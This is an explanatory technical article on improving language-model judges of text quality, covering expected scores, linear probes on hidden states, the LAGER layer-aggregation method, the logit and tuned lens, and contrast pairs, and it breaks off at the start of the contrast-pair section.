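# Using a language model's hidden states to improve its judgments of text quality

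## How language models judge text and what their hidden states are

A large language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text from what comes before it. People built these models to write, but since about 2023 they have also used them to compare chatbots, pick the best of several drafts, and label training examples for other models. A model that grades text in this way is called a judge. In *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge*, Gu, Jiang and colleagues (2024) explain that model judges are appealing because the alternatives have weaknesses. Expert readers give the most thorough assessments but cost the most. Older automatic measures such as BLEU and ROUGE count the words a text shares with a reference text, which is cheap but misses a great deal in a story or a set of instructions.

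People usually get a judgment from a language model judge by asking for one and using the score it writes, called the prompted score. Since 2025, several research groups have instead taken the judgment from the model's hidden states, the vectors of numbers it computes as it produces its answer. Why this might work depends on how the model gets from the prompt to the score.

### Pointwise and pairwise judging

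In pointwise judging the judge scores one text on its own. A minimal prompt looks like this:

> Rate the coherence of this summary from 1 (worst) to 5 (best). Reply with a single integer. Article: [article]. Summary: [summary]. Score:

In pairwise judging it chooses between two texts:

> Here are two summaries of one article. Which is more coherent? Reply with 1 or 2. Article: [article]. Summary 1: [first summary]. Summary 2: [second summary]. Choice:

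Some pairwise prompts allow a tie, and some pointwise prompts replace the scale with a yes-or-no question ("Is this summary coherent?"). A pairwise verdict doesn't show whether both texts are bad, and it can depend on which text comes first. The number of comparisons also grows quickly, since comparing every pair among twenty texts takes 190 comparisons. A pointwise score avoids these problems, but the judge has no other text to compare with the one it is scoring.

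Researchers disagree about which format comes closer to human opinion. Gu and colleagues cite studies that favour pairwise judging. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring the Use of Large Language Models for Reference-Free Text Quality Evaluation*, found instead that ChatGPT came closest to human opinion when it wrote a number for each text. Their explanation was that ChatGPT judged texts so strictly that it found most of them unsatisfactory and had trouble telling two poor ones apart. That was one model in 2023, and the better format probably depends on the judge and the task.

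### From the prompt to the written score

Take the pointwise prompt above. The model first splits it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up each token in a table that gives a vector of $d$ numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. As Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024) describe in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, each layer has two parts, and each part adds something to the vector already there:

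$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \text{attention}_\ell + \text{feedforward}_\ell$$

Here $h_\ell$ is the hidden state at one token position after layer $\ell$. The attention part brings in information from other positions, and the feedforward part transforms the information at this position. Each position can attend only to itself and earlier positions, so only the last position of the prompt, the colon after "Score", can draw on the whole article, the whole summary and the instruction. The model also predicts the score from this position, and most methods that read a judgment from hidden states read it there.

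After the last layer, $L$, the model rescales the hidden state (a step called normalization) and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix $W_U$. The result is one logit for every token in the vocabulary, a raw number that can be positive or negative. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities:

$$p(t) = \frac{e^{z_t}}{\sum_{v} e^{z_v}}$$

where $z_t$ is the logit of token $t$ and the sum runs over the vocabulary.

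Suppose the logits for the tokens "1" to "5" are 0, 1, 2, 4 and 3.5, and every other token has a negligible probability. Their probabilities are then about 1%, 3%, 7%, 55% and 34%. If the model writes the most likely token, which is called greedy decoding, the score is 4. If it draws a token at random according to the probabilities, the score is 4 a little more than half the time and 5 about a third of the time.

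Now take a second summary, with logits of 0, 2, 3.5, 4 and 1. Greedy decoding gives 4 again. But this time the remaining probability lies mostly on 3, where before it lay on 5. The expected score keeps that difference. It is the average of the possible scores, each weighted by its probability:

$$\text{expected score} = \sum_{s=1}^{5} s \cdot p(s)$$

It comes to about 4.2 for the first summary and 3.5 for the second. On the written scores alone, the two summaries tie.

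A chat window shows only the written score. Some commercial interfaces also return probabilities, but only for the few most likely tokens. The interface Chen and colleagues used in 2023 returned five, and one that *Auditing the Judge* (2026) examined returned twenty. Only someone who can run the model can read its hidden states, so research on them uses models with public weights. In a model with 40 layers and hidden states of 5,120 numbers, the hidden states at the colon after "Score" contain about 200,000 numbers, while the prompted score is one of five possible values.

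### Probes

A probe is a small classifier or regression that takes a hidden state as its input. The model itself stays frozen, meaning that its own weights do not change. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, gives the general form: a function $g$ that maps the representation of an input at some layer to a property of interest. For a judge, that property is the quality of a text. The usual choice is a linear probe,

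$$g(h) = w \cdot h + b$$

where $w$ is a vector of weights, one for each number in the hidden state, and $b$ is a constant. With yes-or-no labels, the logistic function $\sigma(g) = 1/(1+e^{-g})$ turns the output into a probability that the text is good.

To train one, a researcher runs the frozen model on a set of labelled texts, saves the hidden state at the score position for one layer, and looks for the $w$ and $b$ that make the probe's outputs match the labels. For a label $y$ of 1 (good) or 0 (bad), the usual quantity to minimize is

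$$-\,y \log \sigma(g(h)) - (1-y)\log\bigl(1-\sigma(g(h))\bigr)$$

which is large when the probe is confident and wrong. For a hidden state of 5,120 numbers the whole probe has 5,121 parameters, and fitting it takes little computing once the hidden states are on disk.

When a judge model answers a yes-or-no question, the difference between its logits for "yes" and "no" is also a weighted sum of the final hidden state, after normalization. The weights are the difference between the two answers' vectors in the unembedding matrix. A linear probe on the last layer computes the same kind of sum with different weights. The model's weights come from its original training, while the probe's are fitted to labels the researcher supplies. Much of the argument about what probes find stems from this difference.

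Researchers prefer linear probes because a more flexible probe can learn to compute something that the model itself never computed. Even so, a linear probe with thousands of weights can fit a few hundred labels perfectly by chance, so only its performance on texts outside its training set is informative. As Belinkov stresses, good performance on those texts shows that the information can be read from the hidden states, but leaves open whether the model uses it.

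### Measures of agreement

Pairwise accuracy is the share of pairs in which the method gives the higher score to the text that the reference, usually a human rater, preferred. Random guessing gives 50%. Pointwise scores can tie, so the accuracy depends on how ties are counted. Strict accuracy counts a tie as an error, and lenient accuracy counts it as a success. Breaking ties at random gives, on average, an accuracy halfway between the two.

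F1 is for classification, for instance sorting texts into good and bad. Precision is the share of texts marked good that really are good, recall is the share of good texts that the method marks as good, and

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \cdot \text{precision} \cdot \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

The F1 score is more informative than accuracy when one class is much rarer than the other. If one text in ten is good, a method that rejects everything is 90% accurate, but its F1 for good texts is zero because it finds none of them.

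A related measure, AUC (the area under the ROC curve), is the chance that a randomly chosen good text scores above a randomly chosen bad one, with ties counting half. It needs no cut-off score between good and bad.

For graded scores, researchers report correlations with human ratings. The Pearson correlation between judge scores $x_i$ and human scores $y_i$ is

$$r = \frac{\sum_i (x_i-\bar{x})(y_i-\bar{y})}{\sqrt{\sum_i (x_i-\bar{x})^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i (y_i-\bar{y})^2}}$$

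where $\bar{x}$ and $\bar{y}$ are the averages. It reaches 1 only if the points lie on a rising straight line. The Spearman correlation replaces the scores by their ranks and then applies the same formula, so it registers order and ignores spacing. Suppose people give five texts the scores 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, and a judge gives them 3.0, 3.1, 3.2, 3.3 and 5.0. The order is perfect and Spearman is 1, but Pearson is only 0.80. A method can therefore look good on one measure and mediocre on the other.

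### What the written score leaves out

The two summaries that tied at 4 were invented, but *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (Girrbach, Su and colleagues, 2025) measured how often such ties occur. It used 5,000 prompts from the Tülu Preference Mixture, a public dataset in which each prompt comes with a preferred and a rejected response. Twelve judge models, three of them trained specifically for judging, scored the responses one at a time on a 5-point and a 10-point scale. Each judge scored each response ten times, sampling at a temperature of 0.7, which favours likely tokens somewhat more than the model's unadjusted probabilities do.

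The scores varied from run to run. Girrbach and colleagues measured how often a score matched the most frequent of the ten given to the same response. The most consistent judges, Qwen2.5 70B and Selene 70B, matched it 70–80% of the time. Prometheus-v2 7B, one of the specialists, and Llama 8B matched it 40–50% of the time. Those low figures are worse than they look, because the most frequent of ten scores on a 5-point scale must appear at least twice, so agreement cannot fall below 20%. The judges wrote feedback before each score, so the ten runs differed in their feedback as well as in the final draw, and the study does not separate these two sources of variation.

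Greedy decoding would remove the random variation in the scores, but they would still bunch near the top of the scale. On the 10-point scale, the preferred responses often scored above 8, but Qwen2.5 70B and Selene-1 gave even the rejected ones an average between 7 and 8. Ties are common because the judges use so little of the scale. On the 5-point scale, Llama 70B scored the preferred response strictly higher in 50.1% of pairs and at least as high in 92.6%, so 42.5% of pairs were ties. The table gives the same breakdown for four of the judges, calculated from the strict and lenient figures of Girrbach and colleagues.

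| Judge | Scale | Right | Tied | Wrong | Accuracy with ties broken at random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B | 1–5 | 50.1% | 42.5% | 7.4% | 71% |
| Llama 70B | 1–10 | 61.2% | 27.1% | 11.7% | 75% |
| Selene 70B | 1–5 | 50.0% | 43.8% | 6.2% | 72% |
| Selene 70B | 1–10 | 56.4% | 34.0% | 9.6% | 73% |
| Qwen2.5 70B | 1–5 | 35.7% | 51.8% | 12.5% | 62% |
| Qwen2.5 70B | 1–10 | 38.9% | 44.2% | 16.9% | 61% |
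| InternLM2.5 20B | 1–5 | 16.9% | 69.0% | 14.1% | 51% |
| InternLM2.5 20B | 1–10 | 34.3% | 33.8% | 31.9% | 51% |

A finer scale reduces the ties, but the last column hardly moves. For Llama 70B the extra steps bring out a little real discrimination. For InternLM2.5 20B they turn ties into coin flips: the judge was at chance on the coarse scale and stays there on the fine one. So a tie is not always a sign of a finer opinion that the scale was too blunt to express. (The comparison of scales is also a little uncertain, because the 10-point prompt, as printed in the paper's appendix, still contains the instruction to write an integer between 1 and 5.)

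Some of the ties may be correct. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) reports that judges become roughly 200% more inconsistent when the candidate answers are closer in quality, and that human raters are also inconsistent on hard cases.

The reference choices in this test came from GPT-4, so "right" in the table means agreement with another language model. Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge*, compared 42 judges with human raters on Indian-language benchmarks. On subjective criteria, the judges agreed with one another as much as the human raters did, but their agreement with the raters was only 58–66% of the agreement among raters. Human labels could change the columns for right and wrong answers, but not the instability, bunching or ties, which don't depend on the reference choices.

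Liu, James and colleagues (2026) found in *JudgeMoE* that scores computed from a judge's whole probability distribution usually beat the single decoded score. Girrbach and colleagues likewise got equal or better results from probabilities and probes on most pairwise tests, though not for every judge.

Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, give an extreme example of how much information can be lost when a model's logits are reduced to an answer. They showed a small model, Qwen3-0.6B, 1,200 candidate conclusions to logical arguments, half of them valid and half made invalid by one change of meaning. The model answered YES to all 1,200, but the difference between its logits for YES and NO still ranked valid conclusions above invalid ones with an AUC of 0.887. Requiring a larger difference for a YES, a correction with one parameter, raised accuracy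 from 50% to 81%.

Villuri and colleagues also state that, in general, the final hidden state determines the logits and, under greedy decoding, the logits determine the answer. Each step can therefore lose information about the right verdict but cannot add any. This does not show where the loss happens. In their experiment a probe reached 0.964, a modest gain over the logits, and for an 8B model of the same family the gain shrank to 0.008. A probe that beats the written score may thus only do what the logits could do with less work, so the fair comparison is with the logits.

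### Two readings of the central claim

All these methods rely on the claim that a model's hidden states contain more information about a text's quality than the score it writes. This is almost trivially true, because the hidden states are computed from the text and will retain much of what makes it good or bad. The claim is informative only when the information can be extracted by a weak method, such as a linear probe trained on a limited number of labels and tested on new texts.

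If a probe on the hidden states judges text better than the model's stated answers do, there are two possible explanations. The model may have formed a better judgment than it states, with the error introduced when it produces an answer, for example by a misplaced threshold, scores bunched together on the scale, or a preference for the first answer. Or the hidden states may merely contain features of the text, such as its length, topic, tone and structure, from which a probe can learn a better judgment. In the second case, the model never made the judgment, and the probe learned it from the labels. The probe then resembles a small reward model, which is a model trained on preferences to give each text a quality score, and it will pick up whatever biases the labels have.

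Villuri's small model fits the first reading well, because its logits already ranked the conclusions by validity without it being trained to tell which were valid. However, logic gives an exact answer about whether a conclusion is valid, and there is no such answer for the quality of a summary.

Evidence from factual questions also favours the first reading, but for a reason that does not carry over to quality. *Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) defines a model's knowledge of a fact as the share of pairs of a correct and an incorrect answer in which the correct one scores higher. Knowledge is hidden if a score computed from the model's internals does better on this measure than any score computed from its output probabilities. In three models, a linear probe beat the best output-based score by a relative 40% on average, ranging from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma. The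 probe learned from labels, but labels about some people's spouses can hardly teach it whom somebody else married, so that information has to come from the model. With quality, labels on one set of summaries can easily teach the probe a rule, such as "shorter is better", that works on the next set.

*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) reports that a probe predicted whether a model would refuse a question or make up an answer 7.4 percentage points better than a baseline that used only the words of the prompt. In predicting whether an answer was correct, the probe beat simple baselines by about 3 points at most, which was within the noise. The paper explains that refusing is the model's own decision, so its hidden states must encode it, while correctness is a relation between the answer and the world that the model need not represent. A human rating of a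 summary seems more like correctness, because the judge's hidden states must encode the score it is about to write but need not encode the score a person would have given.

The largest reported gap between judges' verdicts and a probe on their hidden states could be of either kind. Mukherjee and Sitaram (2026), in *Opening LLM Judges*, tested 50 judges on adversarial pairs from the LLMBar benchmark, in which the answer that looks better on the surface is worse. The judges' verdicts matched the human label 45.6% of the time, which is below chance, while the probe reached 84.6%. But always choosing the shorter answer scores 79.9% on these pairs, and the probe fell to 68.6% when length and eight other surface features were removed. With shuffled labels it scored 50.7%, so the probe does use something beyond those features. It had no advantage when the judges scored single answers against a rubric.

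Several kinds of evidence could distinguish the two readings. If the model has already made the judgment, a method should be able to find it with few labels or none, for example by comparing the hidden states of a contrast pair, two copies of a prompt that differ only in the answer appended. A probe trained on some kinds of text should also work on others. If the probe is learning from general features, another model's hidden states should work about as well. *Masked by Consensus* (2026) describes this in terms of a public part of the hidden state, which any model could compute from the same input, and a private part specific to one model.

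Researchers can also intervene by steering, which means adding a chosen vector to the hidden states while the model runs and checking whether the verdict changes. A change is evidence that the vector's direction can influence the verdict, but it doesn't establish whether the judge relies on that direction without steering. Mukherjee and Sitaram, who ran such interventions on 41 judges, leave that question open.

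## Computing a score from the logits of the last layer and earlier layers

The simplest alternatives to the prompted score need only the judge's next-token probabilities, which are computed from the logits of the last layer. They are therefore the fair baseline for any method that also uses earlier layers. One such method, LAGER, repeats the same calculation at every layer and adds up the results.

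### The expected score

Liu, Iter and colleagues (2023), in *G-EVAL*, made the expected score popular among people who use models as judges. They had noticed that on some tasks one digit, such as 3 on a 5-point scale, dominated the written scores, so the scores varied too little to follow human ratings. The models also wrote whole numbers even when the prompt asked for decimals, which led to ties.

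Suppose a judge gives probabilities of 0.10, 0.50 and 0.40 to the scores 3, 4 and 5. It would write 4, but the expected score is higher:

$$0.10\cdot 3 + 0.50\cdot 4 + 0.40\cdot 5 = 4.3$$

Averaging is the best choice if human raters would give the scores with those frequencies and the aim is a small squared error. In this example, the average squared error is then 0.50 for a guess of 4 and 0.41 for a guess of 4.3, the lowest possible. If only exact matches count, 4 is still the better guess. Liu and colleagues prove the general result in *JudgeMoE*. Real judges seldom have such accurate probabilities, so whether averaging helps in practice has to be tested.

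Weighting each score by its probability helped a little in G-Eval. GPT-4's interface returned no probabilities in 2023, so G-Eval sampled 20 answers per text and used the share of answers that gave each score as its probability. On SummEval, a set of news summaries with human ratings, the weighting raised the average Spearman correlation from 0.502 to 0.514 for GPT-4 and from 0.346 to 0.401 for GPT-3.5.

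Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, ran a broader test with four judges on two sets of human preferences, RewardBench and MT-Bench. The expected score was more accurate than the most likely score in 92 of 120 comparisons. When the judges scored each RewardBench answer on its own from 1 to 9, without writing an explanation first, using the expected score raised accuracy from 84.0% to 88.0% for GPT-4o and from 72.2% to 79.3% for Llama-3.1-8B.

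Most of that gain comes from breaking ties. Llama's most likely scores tied on 35% of the pairs, and on those pairs the expected score picked the right answer 69% of the time. A tie counts as half correct, so breaking the ties adds 0.35 × (69 − 50), or nearly 7 percentage points. A finer scale is no substitute, since GPT-4o's share of ties rose from 17% to 20% when it had 99 possible scores instead of 9. Wang and colleagues also tried other ways of comparing the two distributions, such as the chance that a score drawn from one exceeds a score drawn from the other. These performed within about a point of the expected score, so the choice of method matters little.

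*TrustJudge* (2025) describes the information lost by picking the most likely score as a primary cause of contradictions between a judge's scores and its own pairwise choices.

The best rating scale still has to be found by trial and error. In *JudgeMoE*, Liu and colleagues tried five scales, from 1–3 to 1–100, and each was the best for at least one combination of judge and dataset. They also tested whether the distribution contains useful information that the expected score misses. A model that combined several judges' most likely and expected scores reached a Spearman correlation of 0.367, and adding other summaries of the probabilities, such as their spread, raised it by only 0.01.

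### The probability of "yes"

Another option is to ask the model "Is this response good?" and use the probability of the token "yes" as the score. Girrbach and colleagues compared this score with the expected score and the prompted score on ten pairwise benchmarks and seven sets of single ratings, some given by people and some by GPT-4. The table gives the average results for each score. The prompted scores range from 1 to 10, with ties broken at random.

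| Judge | Pairwise accuracy: prompted | Expected | "Yes" | Pearson with ratings: prompted | Expected | "Yes" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | 74% | 80% | 76% | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.52 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 76% | 80% | 75% | 0.61 | 0.60 | 0.53 |
| Selene-1 70B | 78% | 82% | 74% | 0.63 | 0.64 | 0.52 |
| Qwen3 14B | 74% | 64% | 78% | 0.53 | 0.29 | 0.46 |

For three of the four judges, the expected score is the best way to choose between two texts and about as good as the prompted score at matching ratings. The probability of "yes" correlates less well with ratings, and Girrbach and colleagues point out that it usually lies close to 0 or 1. This compression lowers the Pearson correlation, and multiplying the scores by a constant doesn't help. Using the difference between the logits for "yes" and "no" would spread the scores out. If those are the only two possible answers, probabilities of 0.99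 and 0.999 correspond to differences of 4.6 and 6.9.

But compression can't be the whole explanation. Girrbach and colleagues also had judges rank the answers of 22 models to each of 1,000 prompts, and compared these rankings with GPT-5-Mini's. Only the order matters in that comparison, yet "yes" still did worse than the expected score, by 0.14 for Llama and 0.13 for Selene. Perhaps a yes-or-no question only makes the judge check whether a text is good enough, so it barely separates two texts that both pass easily.

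Qwen3 14B is the exception, and its expected scores correlated negatively (−0.15) with the GPT-5-Mini ranking. Girrbach and colleagues attribute this to poorly calibrated logits. Tokenization may also contribute, because Qwen models split numbers into single digits. A 10 therefore begins with the token "1", and a judge about to write 10 would seem to be giving the lowest score. A scale that stops at 9 avoids this problem. Another judge, Prometheus, failed on both methods because it didn't follow the prompts, and a method that reads the next token only works if that token is the answer.

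Even when both methods work, their results are hard to compare. Möller, Ostermann and colleagues (2026) report in *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* that the same model gives systematically different scores when it rates from 1 to 5 than when it answers True or False. The expected score and the "yes" probability therefore differ partly because the model is answering different questions.

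### LAGER: adding up the layers

Both methods described so far use only the last layer. *Beyond the Surface* (Lai, Zheng and colleagues, NeurIPS 2025) reports that scores computed from some middle layers agreed better with human ratings than scores from the last one. The best layer varied between datasets, so the paper's method, LAGER, combines all the layers.

It starts from an ordinary pointwise prompt and the hidden states at the position where the judge is about to write its score. There is one for each of the $L$ layers, plus $h_0$, the vector that enters the first layer. LAGER multiplies each one by the unembedding matrix $W_U$, as the model itself does only after the last layer, and keeps just the logits of the score tokens, "1" to "5". It then adds these up with one weight $w_\ell$ per layer:

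$$z[s] = \sum_{\ell=0}^{L} w_\ell \,(h_\ell W_U)[s]$$

A softmax over the five sums gives a probability for each score, and the final score is the expected value under these probabilities. This does not change the judge's own output.

For example, suppose the last layer's logits for the scores 3, 4 and 5 are 1, 3 and 2. The softmax gives probabilities of 0.09, 0.67 and 0.24, so the expected score is 4.15. If a middle layer has logits of 2, 2 and 0, averaging the two layers equally gives 1.5, 2.5 and 1, and the expected score falls to 3.91. The most likely score is 4 both before and after averaging.

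The simplest version of LAGER gives every layer the same weight, $1/(L+1)$, and needs no training. If we leave out normalization, as the paper's formulas do, this is equivalent to using the last layer alone with each layer's update scaled down, more so for later layers. Each layer adds an update to the hidden state, and that update remains in the hidden states of all later layers, so an equal average counts early updates more often than late ones. In a model with 32 layers, the first layer's update keeps 97% of its strength, the sixteenth layer's 52%, and the last layer's 3%.

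The tuned version learns the weights from human scores. For a batch $B$ of texts with human scores $y_i$ and LAGER scores $s_i^*$, it minimizes

$$\alpha\left(-\frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{i}\log P_i(y_i)\right) + (1-\alpha)\,\frac{1}{2|B|}\sum_{i}(s_i^*-y_i)^2$$

where $\alpha$ sets the balance between the two terms. (The paper calls the second term mean absolute error, but the formula squares it.) The first term rewards probability on the exact human score and ignores how far away the rest lies. The second looks only at the expected score, so a judge split evenly between 3 and 5 gets full marks when the human score is 4. Together they favour a distribution that is both centred on the human score and concentrated there.

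Training changes only $L+1$ weights, or 33 for a model with 32 layers. Lai and colleagues learned these weights once per model, from 1,000 examples in the HelpSteer dataset, and reused them everywhere else.

### Results on human ratings

They tested six open-weight models on three datasets with human scores from 1 to 5. Flask rates answers on 12 criteria, such as readability and logical correctness. HelpSteer uses five, including helpfulness and verbosity, and BiGGen Bench covers 77 tasks, each with its own criteria. The tuned weights come from HelpSteer, so results on the other two datasets show how well those weights carry over to new material.

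The next table gives Spearman correlations with the human scores, averaged over the three datasets and over prompts with and without written reasoning. The last three columns, calculated from the others, divide the total gain into the gains from using the expected score instead of the most likely score, from weighting all layers equally instead of using only the last layer, and from tuning the weights.

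| Judge | Prompted | Expected | Untuned LAGER | Tuned LAGER | Gain from expectation | From layers | From tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 0.264 | 0.277 | 0.349 | 0.352 | +0.013 | +0.072 | +0.003 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.386 | 0.429 | 0.482 | 0.484 | +0.043 | +0.053 | +0.002 |
| InternLM3-8B | 0.417 | 0.468 | 0.436 | 0.501 | +0.051 | −0.032 | +0.065 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.474 | 0.499 | 0.509 | 0.531 | +0.025 | +0.010 | +0.022 |
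| Mistral-Small-24B | 0.498 | 0.530 | 0.537 | 0.540 | +0.032 | +0.007 | +0.003 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.519 | 0.495 | 0.569 | 0.570 | −0.024 | +0.074 | +0.001 |

Tuned LAGER outperforms the other two methods for every model, on average by 0.070 over the prompted score and 0.047 over the expected score. The gain varies a lot between models. For Mistral-Small-24B, about three quarters of the gain over the prompted score comes from using the expected score, and the extra layers and tuning together add only 0.010.

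For InternLM3-8B, weighting the layers equally gave worse results than the plain expected score, and the extra layers helped only after the weights were trained on human scores. The effects of these steps therefore need to be separated. Training the weights added almost nothing for the other models except Qwen2.5-14B. Lai and colleagues give no confidence intervals for the differences, so differences of a few thousandths mean little.

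Llama-3.3-70B is also unusual because using the expected score lowers its Spearman correlation, though its Pearson correlation rises slightly, from 0.541 to 0.546. A very confident judge gives many texts nearly the same expected score, and in a Spearman correlation the step from 4.001 to 4.002 counts like any other change in rank. This probably makes the baseline look weaker than it is. The untuned layers add 0.046 to this model's Pearson correlation, compared with 0.074 to its Spearman correlation.

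The gains also shrink on other kinds of task and rating scales, where the weights from HelpSteer still work but add little to the expected score. Lai and colleagues used these weights when three models rated the strength of characters' emotions in dialogues from 1 to 9. For Llama-3.1-8B, the correlation with the reference ratings was 0.478 for the prompted score, 0.652 for the expected score and 0.657 for tuned LAGER. The other two models gained 0.017 and 0.004 over the expected score. When two models judged whether questions were answerable, tuned LAGER was 0.004 better than the expected score for one and 0.004 worse for the other.

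### Why the extra layers help

Lai and colleagues tested variants of LAGER on InternLM3-8B and Mistral-7B, with prompts that asked for a score straight away. The table shows Spearman correlations for the most informative variants.

| Variant | InternLM: Flask | InternLM: HelpSteer | Mistral: Flask | Mistral: HelpSteer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tuned LAGER | 0.545 | 0.515 | 0.347 | 0.403 |
| Adding probabilities instead of logits | 0.452 | 0.448 | 0.299 | 0.344 |
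| Most likely score instead of expected score | 0.373 | 0.374 | 0.268 | 0.264 |
| Last layer only, expected score | 0.515 | 0.453 | 0.239 | 0.296 |
| Last layer only, most likely score | 0.423 | 0.388 | 0.266 | 0.267 |

Adding logits beats adding probabilities by 0.048 to 0.093. In a sum of logits, a layer counts for more when its logits for the different scores are further apart. Converting each layer's logits to probabilities before adding them removes much of this difference in scale, which Lai and colleagues argue gives unimportant layers too much influence.

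Liu and colleagues found the same advantage in *JudgeMoE*, which combines the last-layer probabilities of six judges instead of the layers of one. It takes a weighted geometric mean of the probabilities, which is equivalent to adding logits and applying softmax. With the better of two weighting methods, this reached an average correlation of 0.407, compared with 0.383 for ordinary averaging. But one judge that gives the right score almost no probability can outweigh the rest. On one translation dataset, the combination scored 0.038, while the best single judge scored 0.141. A few badly misread layers could do similar damage in LAGER, which might be why equal weights worsened InternLM's results.

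More surprisingly, the third row shows that the extra layers don't help when one takes the most likely score, even with tuning. InternLM gets worse and Mistral stays the same. The layers only improve the order of texts within and between whole-number scores, without helping the judge find the right whole number.

Another possible explanation is that the earlier layers simply flatten the combined distribution. A layer with nearly equal logits for all scores does little else, and flattening alone can change the order of texts. For example, two texts with last-layer logits of (0, 8, 4) and (3, 8, 5) for the scores 3, 4 and 5 have expected scores of 4.02 and 4.04. Dividing all the logits by four changes the expected scores to 4.15 and 4.11, so the first text now ranks higher, without any information from another layer. Tuned weights can also have this effect, since the paper mentions no requirement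 that they add up to 1.

The ablation lacks a fair control, which would use the last layer alone and tune a single number, its weight, on the same 1,000 human scores. In *JudgeMoE*, flattening or sharpening the combined distribution changed the average correlation by only about 0.01, but that test covered a narrow range and used different inputs. It is therefore still unclear how much of LAGER's gain comes from information in the middle layers.

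### Written reasoning

Many judging prompts ask for an explanation before the score. In LAGER's experiments, this helped some prompted scores a great deal. Llama-3.1-8B's average over the three datasets rose from 0.327 to 0.446. Tuned LAGER did slightly worse with an explanation than without one for all six models. Without an explanation, it also beat the prompted score with one every time, and the judge had to write only a score.

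The effect of reasoning varied more across benchmarks than the averages suggest. Reasoning lowered tuned LAGER's correlation for every model on Flask and BiGGen Bench, but raised it for four of the six models on HelpSteer. The weights were also tuned on HelpSteer, though it isn't clear why that would matter.

Wang and colleagues offer a likely mechanism. Once a judge has written that a summary is muddled, that sentence mostly determines the score, and the probabilities concentrate on one value. The expected score then carries little more information than the most likely score. On RewardBench, the average spread of GPT-4o's pointwise scores was 0.103 of the scale without reasoning and 0.039 with it. Dropping the reasoning raised the accuracy of the expected score by 6.5 points on average across the four judges, compared with 1.4 points for the most likely score.

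Smaller models, however, often needed the reasoning to choose between two texts. Without it, Prometheus-2-7B fell from 75.4% to 33.4% on MT-Bench. G-Eval also reports a small benefit from evaluation steps that the model writes in advance (for GPT-4, 0.514 with the steps and 0.500 without), but those steps are general instructions for the task and contain no judgment of any particular text. Wang's and Lai's experiments both used models that give brief explanations when asked, so the results may not hold for newer models trained to reason at length.

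### Reading early layers through the unembedding matrix

LAGER depends on the logit lens, a technique that the blogger nostalgebraist introduced in 2020. The technique applies the unembedding matrix to a hidden state from an earlier layer. *What do your logits know?* (2026) describes the result as what the model would predict if later layers added nothing.

That assumption is where the trouble starts. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, write the model's actual logits in terms of the hidden state at layer $\ell$:

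$$\text{logits} = \text{Norm}\Bigl[h_\ell + \sum_{k>\ell} u_k\Bigr] W_U$$

where $u_k$ is the update from layer $k$. The logit lens sets the whole sum to zero. If the later updates are far from zero on average, the unembedding matrix receives a kind of input it never met in training. Layers may also represent the same feature in different directions, and a few numbers in the hidden state can be so large that they swamp the others.

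The resulting errors can be large. In more than half the layers of BLOOM and OPT 125M, two of the models Belrose and colleagues examined, the lens's top prediction was often the last token the model had read. In GPT-Neo-2.7B, the lens favoured some tokens over others by 4 to 5 bits at most layers. By the same measure, the final predictions of a small and a large Pythia model differ by 0.0068 bits. *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (2025) also concludes that the lens's top predictions in early layers are hard to trust.

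LAGER is partly protected from errors in the logits of earlier layers because it compares only the score tokens with one another. If a layer favours "3" for every text, all the scores shift in a similar way, which disturbs their order less than an error that varies from text to text. But ignoring the other tokens can also make a failure hard to notice, because a softmax over five tokens gives probabilities that sum to 1 even at a layer where none of the five is a plausible next word. Lai and colleagues found that scores from the bottom layers had low or even negative correlations with human scores.

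Logit lens readings of earlier layers can be useful even when they are distorted. *LLM Microscope* (2025) trained classifiers on features from the logit lens to predict whether a model's answer to a question was correct. In all six models, classifiers that used the inner layers did better than those that used only the last layer. However, this result is about factual answers rather than text quality, and the classifiers learned from labels how to interpret the readings. LAGER can learn this only through one weight per layer.

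A good score from a middle layer also does not show that the judge had reached that verdict and then lost it. *PatchLens* (2026) points out that later layers may overwrite a token that ranks first at layer 10, and that information the model relies on may never appear as a top token. Möller, Ostermann and colleagues add that the directions the lens picks out need not be the ones the model uses in later computation.

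Belrose and colleagues' remedy is the tuned lens, which learns a correction for each layer before applying the unembedding matrix:

$$\text{TunedLens}_\ell(h_\ell) = \text{Norm}[A_\ell h_\ell + b_\ell]\,W_U$$

The matrix $A_\ell$ converts the layer's hidden states into the form the last layer uses, and $b_\ell$ approximates the average of the updates that later layers would have made. Training uses the model's own final prediction as the target, so it requires no human labels. Adding $A_\ell$ and $b_\ell$ made the predictions read from earlier layers much less biased and better at predicting the next token.

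When a language model is used as a judge, training the lens to match the final layer's output keeps the lens from learning a new judgment from labels. But it also moves every layer's score closer to the final layer's score, which LAGER is meant to improve on. Training the lens's correction on human scores instead would avoid this effect, and the result would be a probe.

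## Comparing two texts with contrast pairs

Human labels for text quality are expensive, so a probe that needs none would be useful. In *Improving Preference Extraction In LLMs By Identifying Latent Knowledge Through Classifying Probes*, Maiya, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested linear probes that choose the better of two texts. They fitted some probes with labels and others without, and both kinds usually agreed with human raters better than the language models' own choices did when prompted. Both kinds use contrast pairs, which are pairs of prompts that differ only in the answer appended.

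### From two prompts to one direction

The judge receives both texts and the beginning of an answer:

> Here are two summaries of one article. Choice 1: [first summary]. Choice 2: [second summary]. Which is more coherent? Between Choice 1 and Choice 2, the more coherent summary is Choice

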